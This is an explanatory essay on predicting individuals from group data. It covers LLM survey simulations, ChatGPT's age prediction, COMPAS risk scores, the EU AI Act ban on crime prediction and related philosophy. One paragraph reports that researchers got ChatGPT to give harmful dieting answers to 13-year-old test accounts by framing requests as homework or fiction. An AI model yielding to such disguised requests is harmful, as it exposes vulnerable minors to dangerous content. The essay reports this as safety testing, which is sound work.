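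Park and colleagues suggest that what people say about themselves may not reveal how they act when money or reputation is at stake. They propose adding records of people's behaviour to the interviews. This fits the weighting rule insurers use to predict a driver's accidents from their past accidents rather than from an interview about safe driving.

### When a label predicts as well as a record

Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025), in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, compared how well demographics and earlier opinions predict people's stances on a wider range of topics. The 5,775 people in their data were members of a debate website who had taken sides on statements such as "Euthanasia should be legal". Nine small open models predicted each member's most recent stances from a demographic profile, earlier stances, or both. The scores below are averages over the nine models,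 on a measure that gives equal weight to predicting agreement and disagreement. A model that guessed at random would score about 50.

| Topic | No information | Demographics | Earlier stances | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 50.0 | 63.1 | 62.3 | 65.7 |
| Politics | 50.1 | 57.5 | 56.8 | 58.5 |
| Sports | 46.4 | 48.4 | 52.3 | 51.8 |
| Cars | 41.9 | 47.5 | 56.3 | 56.4 |
| All topics | 50.5 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 57.8 |

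Demographics and earlier stances were about equally useful overall, but demographics did slightly better for religion and politics, while earlier stances did better for sports and cars. Malone and colleagues suggest that religious and political beliefs are closely tied to social identity, while opinions about sports depend more on personal experience. The figures for cars are uncertain because they come from only 51 statements.

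However, the demographic profiles included members' political and religious ideology. If a profile describes someone as agnostic, a model can predict fairly well whether they think a god created the universe. "Agnostic" is a type label, but it is also something the person has said about their beliefs. The comparison does not show how well models would predict answers using only labels that don't describe beliefs, such as "23-year-old man". Peng and colleagues and Park and colleagues also counted political ideology as a demographic fact.

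The members had an average of 16 earlier stances, many of them on unrelated topics, so the test may understate how much a relevant record can help. Most models did worse with more than 50 earlier stances, perhaps because they had trouble using so much text. The models were small, and a stronger one might be better at finding the relevant stances.

People with unusual opinions are likely to gain least from any of these methods, and even a long record of their past answers may not be enough to predict them well. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, 2026) tested simulations built from years of household panel members' answers against the same people's later answers. The simulations did best on questions that most people answer alike and for people with common patterns of answers, and worst on rare or very varied answers. Changing the language model mattered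 less than these differences.

### How simulations flatten groups

A simulation can be the best available guess about each individual and still misrepresent the group. Suppose 60% of a group support a policy, and a model is given only each person's group membership. Its best prediction for each member is "support", which is right 60% of the time but makes the simulated group unanimous. If the model instead predicts "support" for a random 60% of members, the simulated group matches the real split, but only 52% of the individual predictions are correct. The model needs more information about each person to match the group and also predict individuals well.

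Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested four models against 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups. They found that the models misrepresented what members of a group think and made them seem too much alike. They were also concerned that a prompt such as "answer as a Black woman" treats identity as if it determined a person's views. All three problems could make a stereotype look like a finding about real people, and members of the group would have had no chance to correct it.

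Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, found similar problems in 2026. Smith (2026) reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal. In a companion report, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), Smith adds that the errors were especially common for Republicans and Black adults.

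Park and colleagues measured how much personal information reduces this flattening. The first row of the table compares how much answers varied from person to person. The second gives the average strength of the correlation between political ideology and other attitudes.

| Measure | Demographics | Interview and survey answers | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation between people | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
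| Link between ideology and attitudes | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The second row directly measures false uniformity. In the demographic simulations, whether someone was liberal or conservative predicted their other opinions far more strongly than it does in real life. Interviews and surveys removed about 60% of the excess.

Flattening can also mislead researchers who use simulations to plan experiments. One experiment in the study compared two groups with different amounts of power to see whether power affected their trust in others. The real groups differed modestly, but in the demographic simulations, all 513 members of one group made the choice the researchers were counting, compared with only one of 539 in the other.

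A researcher who relied on that result would conclude that two people per group were enough to detect the effect, when the real experiment needed 145. With simulations based on interviews and surveys, the researcher would still conclude that only eight were needed.

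## ChatGPT's guess at whether a user is under 18

The survey simulations used facts about a person, such as their age, to predict what they would say. ChatGPT's age prediction does the reverse, estimating from how someone uses an account whether they are under 18. That estimate changes what the chatbot will do for them.

OpenAI announced the plan in September 2025 and began introducing it on 20 January 2026. The version for under-18s has been called ChatGPT for Teens since August 2026. It consists of settings, filters and features within ChatGPT that OpenAI switches on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17.

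### From account activity to a label

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) names four signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active, patterns of use over time, and the age the user has stated. OpenAI updated its support pages on 7 October, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026). OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* now also lists the general topics a user talks about. OpenAI does not explain there how much each signal counts, or which topics and hours suggest a teenager.

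Apart from the stated age, these signals indicate a user's age only because teenagers tend to use ChatGPT differently from adults. Someone who asks about algebra homework at four in the afternoon resembles a teenager, but could be a parent or a teacher. The system therefore guesses the user's age category from their behavior, then guesses that they need what people in that category usually need.

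OpenAI automatically places users in the teen version of ChatGPT if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The second rule applies even to someone who gave an adult's birth date at sign-up. A user's claim to be an adult is weak evidence, like a game player's claim to be human, because teenagers have more reason to pretend to be adults than adults have to pretend to be teenagers.

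The estimate can also change, so an account that has had the adult version for months may move to the teen one. The user then receives an email and a prompt to verify their age. The account stays open and still answers ordinary questions, but ChatGPT reduces several kinds of content:

- graphic violence and gore
- viral challenges that could encourage risky behaviour
- sexual, romantic or violent role play
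- material that promotes extreme beauty standards, unhealthy dieting or body shaming

OpenAI also stops showing advertisements in the account. A parent who has linked their own account to it can manage some settings and may receive alerts about serious risks, but cannot read the conversations.

### One flagged account in three

A system can be right about most people and still be wrong about many of those it flags. As an invented example, suppose 10% of a million accounts belong to minors, and a system flags 90% of the minors and 5% of the adults. It would flag 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so a third of the people it flagged would be adults.

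| | Minors | Adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90,000 | 45,000 | 135,000 |
| Not flagged | 10,000 | 855,000 | 865,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |

The system classifies 94.5% of accounts correctly, but one in three accounts it flags as under 18 belongs to an adult. Adults outnumber minors nine to one, so even a small error rate among adults means many are wrongly flagged.

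The share of flagged accounts that belong to adults depends heavily on how many users are minors. If minors hold 2% of accounts, 73% of the flagged accounts belong to adults. If minors hold 30%, about 11% do. Testing the system on equal numbers of teenagers and adults will therefore mislead a developer about how often a flag is correct in actual use.

The flags are wrong more often among the accounts where the prediction makes a difference. Suppose 60,000 of the 100,000 minors give their true age at sign-up. OpenAI places them in the teen version anyway, so the prediction matters only for the other 40,000 and for the adults. If the system still flags 90% of those 40,000 minors and 5% of adults, it overrides the birth dates given by 36,000 minors and 45,000 adults. More than half of the people whose stated age it rejects were telling the truth.

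OpenAI does not appear to have published the real error rates. There are none in its announcements or on its help page, where it concedes that age prediction "is not perfect". The company has added evaluations for under-18s to its system cards, the documents it publishes about its models, but it describes the evaluations as tests of how the models handle sensitive content, so they would not show how often the system gets someone's age wrong.

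The Wall Street Journal reported that ChatGPT's age-prediction system at one point misidentified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. OpenAI told the Journal that the system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

Engadget reports that around 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT each week, so a 12% error rate could affect up to 12 million of them. Fewer would be without protection, because teenagers who give their true age get the teen version whatever the system predicts. The report gives no error rate for adults, and without one nobody can calculate what share of flags are wrong. In the invented million, a system that misses 12% of minors would be wrong in 9% of its flags if it flagged 1% of adults, and in 61% if it flagged 15% of adults.

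### Why OpenAI errs towards protection

OpenAI says in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that it puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these conflict. If it is not confident about someone's age, or has incomplete information, it gives them the under-18 version of ChatGPT and leaves adults to prove their age.

This policy can be written as a cutoff. Let p be the probability that a user is a minor, and suppose that giving a minor the adult version is r times as bad as giving an adult the teen version. Flagging the account does less expected harm if

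p × r > 1 − p, which means p > 1 / (r + 1)

If flagging an adult is as bad as missing a minor, the system should flag an account only when the user is more likely than not to be a minor. If missing a minor is nine times as bad, the cutoff falls to 10%. If it is 19 times as bad, the cutoff is 5%, and about 19 in 20 users just above it are adults. Such a policy is expected to flag adults, so the number of these mistakes alone doesn't show that the system is working badly.

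A low cutoff most affects users the system knows little about. In the invented million, a new account with no useful signals has a 10% chance of belonging to a minor, so a 5% cutoff would put every such account in the teen version. OpenAI has not published its cutoff or how it weighs the harm of one mistake against the other.

The right ratio also depends on what the adult version allows. At the time of the Journal's report, OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" with erotic text conversations. Engadget reports that the company's advisory council on wellbeing warned that minors would almost certainly find ways to use it. Each added feature that is unsuitable for minors makes it more harmful to mistake a minor for an adult, which justifies flagging more adults as minors.

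An adult mistakenly placed in the teen version may be unable to continue a violent or romantic story, but receives a notice and can object. A teenager mistakenly placed in the adult version loses the protections, and may not know or may prefer it that way. Complaints are therefore mostly about adults mistaken for teenagers, and can't show how many teenagers the system misses.

Such complaints appeared soon after the rollout. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that "more than a few" adult subscribers had ended up in the teen version, but it did not count them. It suggested that new accounts, late-night use and questions on subjects that interest teenagers might be the cause, even for people who had long paid for the most expensive plan. This is plausible given the signals OpenAI lists, but it is a guess about how the system weighs them.

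If that is right, most of the users the system misclassifies are adults whose habits are unusual for their age. A secondary-school teacher who plans lessons with ChatGPT every afternoon may look like a teenager week after week. More observations of the same kind would make the system more confident in the wrong label.

### What verification corrects and what it costs

An adult can correct the label through Persona, an outside company that checks ages for OpenAI. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID, or both. If the user submits an ID, Persona checks the date of birth and compares the photo with the selfie. If Persona confirms that the user is 18 or over, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops running age prediction on the account.

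A selfie or an identity document is much better evidence of a person's age than their usual hours of use, but the selfie is the weaker of the two. OpenAI says it receives either a date of birth or an age prediction. A selfie alone doesn't show a date of birth, so it presumably produces another estimate, based on the person's face, and a 19-year-old who looks 16 could still need a document.

Some Reddit users discussing the change objected more to the age check than to being wrongly judged under 18. One, quoted by TechRadar, called it a "great way to force people to upload selfies". OpenAI says that Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days of verification, and that OpenAI never receives either. Early in the rollout, TechRadar reported that Persona passed back only a yes or no. According to the current help page, it passes back a date of birth, which reveals more than whether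 someone is an adult.

Users who do not verify their age still lose some privacy, because OpenAI predicts it by analysing what they talk about and when. The help page suggests verification to users who do not want this analysis. They can either give a selfie or a document once to a different company or let OpenAI keep drawing conclusions from their behaviour. The page also gives an email address for objections to the use of personal data for age prediction, a form of profiling that the law restricts in some places.

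In January, OpenAI promised that misclassified users would always have a fast and simple way to confirm their age. According to its current help page, however, the availability of verification varies by account. Adults can verify their age at any time if an updated prediction has moved them out of the adult version, but others have to check whether the option works for them.

Where verification is available, it helps only the people who use it. If half of the 45,000 wrongly flagged adults in the invented example verify their age, 22,500 remain in the teen version, where they hold one in five accounts. These adults are likely to include people who lack suitable documents and people who object most strongly to sharing them.

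OpenAI could avoid guessing by asking all users to verify their age. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, recommends something close to this in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). It says OpenAI should treat all users as underage unless it has verified that they are adults. In the invented example of a million users, this would protect the 10,000 minors whom the prediction misses, if no minor could cheat the check. But all 900,000 adults, instead of 45,000, would have to verify their age or accept the restrictions, which is about 86 more adults for each additional minor protected.

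### Teenagers the system did not identify

The institute also tested whether the prediction works. Its testers set up several accounts with a stated age of 19 and used them as young teenagers might. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They asked about puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework, and some said outright that they were 13.

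ChatGPT never switched these accounts to the teen version or asked for proof of age, even though it acknowledged in its replies that the user was a minor and gave the correct age. It used this information in the conversation, but the account's label did not change. The institute warns that parents who see such replies may wrongly assume that the teen protections are on.

The result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's policy of choosing the safer version when in doubt. Seven days may have been too short for a system that relies on long-term patterns, and the stated age of 19 may have counted as evidence that the user was an adult. The test accounts may also have been excluded, since OpenAI applies the teen version only to "eligible" accounts, and the institute asks OpenAI to clarify which accounts age prediction covers. The test involved too few accounts to give an error rate. Still, a statement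 that the user is 13 is much stronger evidence than the time of day, and a system that errs towards protection should respond to it.

### Failures of the protections themselves

Most of the institute's tests used accounts with a stated age between 13 and 17. OpenAI already treated the users of these accounts as teenagers, so any failure in these tests came from the protections rather than the age prediction.

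The testers ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. ChatGPT consistently refused romantic and sexual role play and generally did not provide methods of self-harm, but it was less reliable at providing crisis resources. Psychiatrists had identified 201 prompts that called for such a resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a professional. On accounts with a stated age of 13, ChatGPT provided one in 77% of cases before the launch and 74% after it. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, while the share that encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%.

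Alerts to parents were also unreliable. More than a dozen new teen accounts, each linked to a parent's, produced no alerts during explicit conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Some of the test accounts had not been linked for that long, but others had.

The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so the new teen settings may not have caused the differences in results.

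The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also found failures on four accounts with a stated age of 13. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that ChatGPT gave harmful answers to some direct questions, and to many more when researchers disguised their requests as homework or fiction. As in the institute's main tests, ChatGPT already had the right age, so better age prediction would not have prevented these failures.

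A teenager benefits only if the system identifies them as a minor and the protections then work. If the system identifies 90% of minors and the protections work in 80% of the identified minors' risky conversations (again, invented figures), 72% of all minors' risky conversations get effective protection. Perfect age prediction would raise this only to 80%.

The category "under 18" also covers people with very different needs, so treating them alike assumes a uniformity that doesn't exist, even when the label is correct. The institute compared accounts with stated ages of 13 and 17 and detected no meaningful difference in language, complexity or topics. On matched mental health prompts, the average reply after the launch required roughly a tenth-grade reading level, typical of 15- and 16-year-olds.

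### One response for everyone who might be asking

A chatbot can also take young users into account without deciding which users are young. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Claude models should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to imagine the full range of people who might send a message and to choose the response that would be the best policy for all of them. Anthropic also warns Claude against unfounded assumptions about a user's age, but Claude can still act on clear evidence, such as a user saying they are 13.

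Suppose 1,000 adults and 50 minors each ask for a plan for a strict fast. A detailed plan is worth 3 points to an adult but does 80 points of harm to a minor. General advice about safe weight loss is worth 2 points to an adult and 1 to a minor. These values are invented and leave out the harm a strict fast would do to some adults. The table compares giving everyone the same response, either the plan or the advice, with using an age prediction to choose between them. The prediction flags 90% of minors and 5% of adults. Flagged users get the general advice, and everyone else gets the detailed plan.

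| Approach | Adults | Minors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed plan for everyone | 3,000 | −4,000 | −1,000 |
| General advice for everyone | 2,000 | 50 | 2,050 |
| Response depends on predicted age | 2,950 | −355 | 2,595 |

If everyone has to get the same response, general advice is clearly better. Age prediction has a higher total because most adults get the plan they asked for, but it still harms the five minors it misses. Someone who thinks protecting those five matters more than a small benefit to hundreds of adults would choose general advice for everyone. Age prediction also no longer has the higher total if it misses 12 or more of the 50 minors.

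Choosing one response still requires a category-based prior, because the model has to estimate who sends such messages. If only 10 minors sent the message along with the 1,000 adults, the detailed plan would have the higher total, 2,200 points against 2,010. The model could also overlook an unusual group. If a request is dangerous enough, even one harmful outcome in a million could justify a refusal, so small errors in estimating who sends it can matter.

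The two approaches treat atypical users differently. Under age prediction, an adult who uses ChatGPT like a teenager may lose access to a range of content until they verify their age. Under the single-response approach, that adult may get a more cautious answer than they need, but they do not have to prove anything. A teenager who uses ChatGPT like an adult gets the adult version under age prediction, with no allowance for their age in its settings. With a single response, the teenager benefits from whatever caution the model applies to everyone, but gets no parental controls or other features designed for their age.

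ChatGPT's approach serves teenagers who are honest about their age better in one respect, because OpenAI offers them a version of its product. Common Sense Media notes that Anthropic restricts Claude to people aged 18 and over, but relies on users to report their own age. In a separate assessment, Common Sense Media (2026) found that Claude often asks users to confirm their age before it discusses sensitive subjects such as mental health, and that these checks are not foolproof. Asking for a user's age intrudes on their privacy much less than asking for a selfie, but a teenager who lied about their age at sign-up can lie again.

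## Criminal risk scores and the objection to judging people by group

Courts and probation services in the United States widely use *risk assessment* tools, which compare a person with past offenders and estimate how likely similar people are to commit another crime. An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager can often correct the mistake with a selfie or a document, but a defendant rated as likely to reoffend has no comparable proof, because the predicted crime has not happened and may never happen. Some defendants object even if the statistics are right, because they believe a court should judge them as individuals.

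### Eric Loomis's sentence

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the judge received a report that included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe, now called equivant. Loomis scored high on all three risks it measured: misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. The two sentences totaled six years in prison and five years of supervision.

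COMPAS draws on a defendant's criminal file and an interview. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, the questions include whether the person's parents have ever been to jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. Scores run from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 counted as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Each score ranks the person against a comparison group. A score of 8 means they were rated riskier than roughly 70 to 80% of that group, not that they have an 80% chance of reoffending.

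Loomis argued that the judge had sentenced him on group data, although Wisconsin law entitled him to a sentence based on his own charges and character. His expert witness compared COMPAS to the way insurers sort drivers into risk groups. Northpointe wrote in its own user guide that risk assessment predicts the behaviour of groups, not individuals. As an example of what can go wrong, Wisconsin's corrections department said that a young, unemployed offender who was first arrested early in life and has failed under supervision before will get a medium or high score for violence, even with no violent offence on record.

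The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis, and no justice dissented. It reasoned that a judge who considers the score along with everything else has more information, and can therefore reach a more individual sentence. But it barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and from letting it settle whether an offender can live safely in the community. It also required every report containing a COMPAS score to warn judges that:

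- the company keeps the weights and the calculation secret
- the scores rest on group data, so they identify groups of high-risk offenders and not a particular high-risk individual
- some studies suggest that the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk
- the comparison group is a national sample, and nobody had yet checked the tool on Wisconsin's population
- the corrections department, for which the company designed COMPAS, needed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not sentencing

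The US Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2017.

These rules are hard to follow. A judge may use the score to help assess whether someone can safely stay in the community, but not to decide whether to send them to prison, and for many defendants these are the same decision. In Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the law professor Christopher Slobogin said that, all else being equal, a high score will make a defendant much less likely to avoid prison or get the minimum sentence. Loomis's judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, but there is no way to check this.

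If 60 of every 100 people with a certain score reoffend, the score cannot show which 60. This is true of any uncertain forecast, and 60% is still the best estimate for each person if the judge knows nothing else. The warning about group data matters when the judge does know something else. The corrections department expected its staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases because of circumstances the tool does not take into account, and the company's guide encouraged them to override it.

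Loomis's score came from his own record as well as his membership of a group. The report listed 12 arrests, four new charges or arrests while on probation and at least five returns to custody while on parole. Loomis could check these facts, but not how much each should raise his score, which was determined by the records of other offenders.

### Age and prior convictions

Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) describes how Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested how much COMPAS adds to predictions based on a few basic facts. They used the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Paid online participants read short descriptions of 1,000 defendants' age, sex and criminal history, and predicted who would commit another crime within two years. Dressel and Farid also fitted simple statistical formulas to the county's data.

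| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Predicting that nobody will reoffend | 52% |
| Participants, on average | 62% |
| Participants, with their answers pooled | 67% |
| COMPAS | 65% |
| Formula using the seven facts that participants saw | 67% |
| Formula using only age and number of prior convictions | About the same as COMPAS |

The last row is the most relevant to Loomis's complaint. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that the formula with two facts performed almost identically to COMPAS. The other information COMPAS used therefore did little to improve its yes-or-no predictions in Broward County. A court could print the two-fact formula as a table, with age along one side and convictions along the other, and everyone in the same cell would get the same prediction.

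Two methods can be equally accurate and still make different predictions. COMPAS and the pooled participants agreed about only 69.2% of the 1,000 defendants. Combined with their accuracy, this implies that both were right about 507 defendants and both were wrong about 185. For the remaining 308, one method predicted reoffending and the other did not, so the label would depend on which method a court used.

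The company, equivant, disputed the study in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, which states that the risk score uses six inputs, not the 137 that Dressel and Farid had reported, because most of the questions assess what help a person needs. If so, the score was even less individual than the length of the questionnaire suggests. The company also suspected that Dressel and Farid had developed and tested the two-fact formula on the same people, which would exaggerate its accuracy, but they had repeatedly fitted it to 80% of the defendants and tested it on the rest. All the defendants came from one county, so the formula might do worse elsewhere.

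Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, objected that the experiment gave the participants an unfair advantage. They saw only facts known to predict reoffending, and learned after each answer whether they had been right. Judges have to pick out what matters from a long file and rarely find out what happened later.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) tested this criticism in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. They got nearly the same result as Dressel and Farid under similar conditions, but algorithms beat people in three other datasets. One of these covered only arrests for violent crime, and 11% of its defendants were later arrested for one. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, and participants who received no feedback were right 60% of the time. But predicting that nobody would be arrested for a violent crime would also be right 89% of the time.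 As with the scores for digital twins, telling people apart does little to raise this measure of accuracy.

Lin and colleagues also measured how well each method ranked people by risk. Adding ten more facts about each person, such as their education, employment and drug use, improved the statistical model's ranking but hardly changed its yes-or-no accuracy. In a group where 9% returned to prison, the half that the model rated riskiest included 80% of those who returned. The half that participants rated riskiest included 58%, compared with the 50% expected from picking at random. Age and past convictions may be nearly enough for a yes-or-no forecast, but a court comparing two people's risk can learn more from the rest of their files.

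### The European ban

The European Union has written part of Loomis's objection into law. Article 5(1)(d) of its AI Act bans AI systems that use only profiling or an assessment of personality traits and characteristics to predict whether a person will commit a crime. According to the Act's preamble, authorities should judge people on their actual behaviour. The preamble's examples of such characteristics include nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car.

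The word "solely" leaves a good deal outside the ban. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by a privacy think tank, lists several exclusions:

- systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime
- predictions about places, such as which parts of a city will have more burglaries, without profiles of individuals
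- predictions about administrative offences
- predictions about companies and other organisations, unless they target particular people
- systems used only for national security

The ban can apply to private companies that act for the police or have a legal duty to look for crime, as banks do with money laundering.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) address the risk that someone could avoid the ban by adding one token fact to a profile. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that any additional element must be real, substantial and meaningful. For example, the guidelines would allow a system that flags suspicious behaviour in a crowd if a person then meaningfully assesses what it flagged. Systems that fall outside the ban for reasons like this count as high-risk, so the Act requires human oversight and other safeguards for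 them.

The EU AI Act's ban on predicting crime from profiling can apply to individual evidence as well as group evidence. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which covers any automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, including data about that person's own past behaviour. A detailed prediction from one person's habits could therefore be illegal, while a cruder one could be legal if it supported an investigator who already had evidence of a crime. A tool like COMPAS would probably count as high-risk instead of banned, because it relies heavily on a criminal record and a judge makes the decision, though this would depend on how a court used it.

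The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and authorities must assess each case separately, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Breaches of Article 5 can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Privacy Forum calls the enforcement system highly fragmented. Police forces are the users most likely to want such a tool, but they have no turnover, and the Act lets each member state decide how far to fine its own public bodies.

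As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have announced a penalty under the crime-prediction ban. Denmark's digital agency completed its first inspections for prohibited AI in September, but these covered businesses such as telemarketing firms (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). An addition to Article 5 concerning sexual images made without consent took effect on 2 December (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

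Older laws may matter more in practice. The Dutch probation service used a reoffending tool called OxRec about 44,000 times a year. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that an investigation found the tool misjudged risk in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data, broke privacy law and risked discrimination. The justice ministry told the service to fix the tool or stop using it. These complaints are about bad predictions, though, while Loomis's objection was meant to apply to good ones too.

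### What it means to treat someone as an individual

The moral argument behind that objection has three steps:

1. Everyone has a right that others treat them as an individual.
2. Predicting what a person will do from statistics about a group violates this right.
3. Such a prediction therefore wrongs the person, even if it is accurate.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one premise. Both premises depend on what "treat as an individual" means. On the strictest reading, nobody may draw any conclusion about a person from what other people have done. Two philosophers have proposed less demanding accounts.

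Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *"We Are All Different"* (2011), argues that a decision-maker treats someone as an individual if the decision uses all the relevant information reasonably available, statistical or not. A judge meets this standard by reading the whole file and also consulting statistics, but not by sentencing on age and neighbourhood without reading the file. Ignoring a relevant statistic can therefore also be a failure to treat someone as an individual. The Wisconsin court reasoned similarly when it held that a COMPAS score could help a judge individualise a sentence.

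This account explains why leaving someone's file unread seems insulting. But it comes close to a general rule for using evidence well, and it is not obvious why carelessness with evidence would violate a *right* of the person concerned. It also gives no reason to leave out race or sex if they improve the prediction. Lippert-Rasmussen accepts that some uses of statistics are wrong, but does not think they are wrong because they fail to treat people as individuals.

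Benjamin Eidelson's *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) sets two conditions for a judgement to respect a person as someone who directs their own life. First, the judgement must give reasonable weight to evidence of how the person has used their freedom to shape their life, if that evidence is relevant and reasonably available. Second, if the judgement is about the person's choices, it must not disparage their ability to make those choices for themselves. A judge who says that young men from a certain street "always end up back here" breaks the second condition by treating a choice as already settled.

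Dressel and Farid's formula, which uses age and past convictions, illustrates the difference. Nobody chooses their age, but convictions are mostly evidence of what a person has chosen to do. Eidelson thinks judges should give special attention to the convictions, while Lippert-Rasmussen regards both as simply relevant information. The table applies the three readings to four invented cases.

| What the judge does | Strictest reading | Lippert-Rasmussen | Eidelson |
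|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts from age and neighbourhood, with the file unread | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| Reads everything, then uses statistics about people with similar records | Violation | No violation | No violation, if the person's choices get reasonable weight |
| Uses age because nothing else is available | Violation | No violation | No violation, unless the judge treats the crime as inevitable |
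| Reads everything, but gives almost no weight to five years of deliberate effort to avoid crime, because age predicts better | Violation | No violation | Probably a violation |

The fourth case also shows the weak point of Eidelson's view. If those five years predict little, giving them more weight makes the forecast less accurate, which may harm other people. If they predict a lot, the judge has misread the evidence. Eidelson's condition makes a practical difference only when respect and accuracy conflict, and "reasonable weight" does not specify how much accuracy to give up.

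### Does every prediction rely on groups?

Frederick Schauer disputes the second premise in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). He argues that evidence which seems to be about one individual also depends on generalisations. A court believes an eyewitness because people who see something clearly and have no reason to lie are usually right. A man's five returns to custody suggest that he will break the rules again only because people who have often broken rules tend to keep breaking them. If using a generalisation violates someone's rights, then almost every verdict, medical diagnosis and job interview does too.

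The actuaries' weighting rule lets a long personal record outweigh the category, but it needs data on many people to set how much that record should count. This complicates the obvious response that a man's own past is a different kind of evidence from other people's. Someone who relies on a defendant's past without statistics is still assuming how much it should count, probably without noticing.

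Schauer is therefore right that prediction cannot avoid groups altogether. Some generalisations are still better than others. "People aged 19 reoffend" and "people with this record, this job and this treatment history reoffend" are both claims about groups, but the second uses much more of what a court could find out. Schauer also grants that society may have good reasons to forbid some accurate generalisations, particularly those based on race, and to accept the drawbacks of doing without them.

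Each of these readings creates a problem for the original argument. On the strictest reading, the second premise is true but the first is implausible, because nobody could respect such a right and still make predictions. On Lippert-Rasmussen's or Eidelson's reading, the first premise is reasonable but the second is not true in general, because group statistics violate the right only when someone uses them in place of better evidence or in a way that slights the person's choices.

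A defendant could accept all this and still argue that a sentence should fit the crime already committed and not depend on predictions at all, even individual ones. The Wisconsin Supreme Court partly agreed, calling risk scores "a poor fit" for deciding how long or severe a sentence should be, and quoting scholars who warn against giving people more time than they morally deserve. This is a strong objection to some uses of COMPAS, but it applies equally to a judge's own hunch about whether someone will reoffend. It is therefore an objection to punishing people for their predicted behaviour, whether or not the prediction uses groups.

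### One defendant, three probabilities

Even a court that accepts group statistics has to decide which group to use. Take as a hypothetical defendant a 19-year-old woman charged with a misdemeanour (a less serious crime) in Broward County. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* gives the number of people in the county's data who reoffended within two years, and her risk can be calculated from these figures in several ways.

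| Reference class | Reoffended | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 18 to 20 | 173 of 220 | 79% |
| Women | 530 of 1,395 | 38% |
| People charged with a misdemeanour | 1,052 of 2,548 | 41% |

She belongs to all three groups, and all three percentages are correct. Her lawyer can truthfully say that people like her usually stay out of trouble, and the prosecutor can truthfully say that nearly four in five people like her do not.

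The narrowest group, young women charged with misdemeanours, is probably too small to give a reliable rate. If the three characteristics were unrelated, only about 15 of the 7,214 people in the data would belong to it, and a rate calculated from 15 people could easily be off by 12 percentage points through chance alone. Adding the defendant's job, family and previous conduct would narrow the group further, until she was its only member and there was no one else from whom to calculate a rate.

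A formula can combine the facts about her without needing people who match her on all of them. Across the whole dataset, the odds of reoffending are 0.93 to 1. Being under 21 multiplies those odds by 3.97, being a woman by 0.66 and facing a misdemeanour charge by 0.76. If each fact has the same effect regardless of the others, her odds are about 1.85 to 1, or a 65% probability. This is arguably the best of the four estimates, but it depends on the choice of formula, as the others depend on the choice of group. The assumption behind this formula may be false. For example, being young might matter much less for women.

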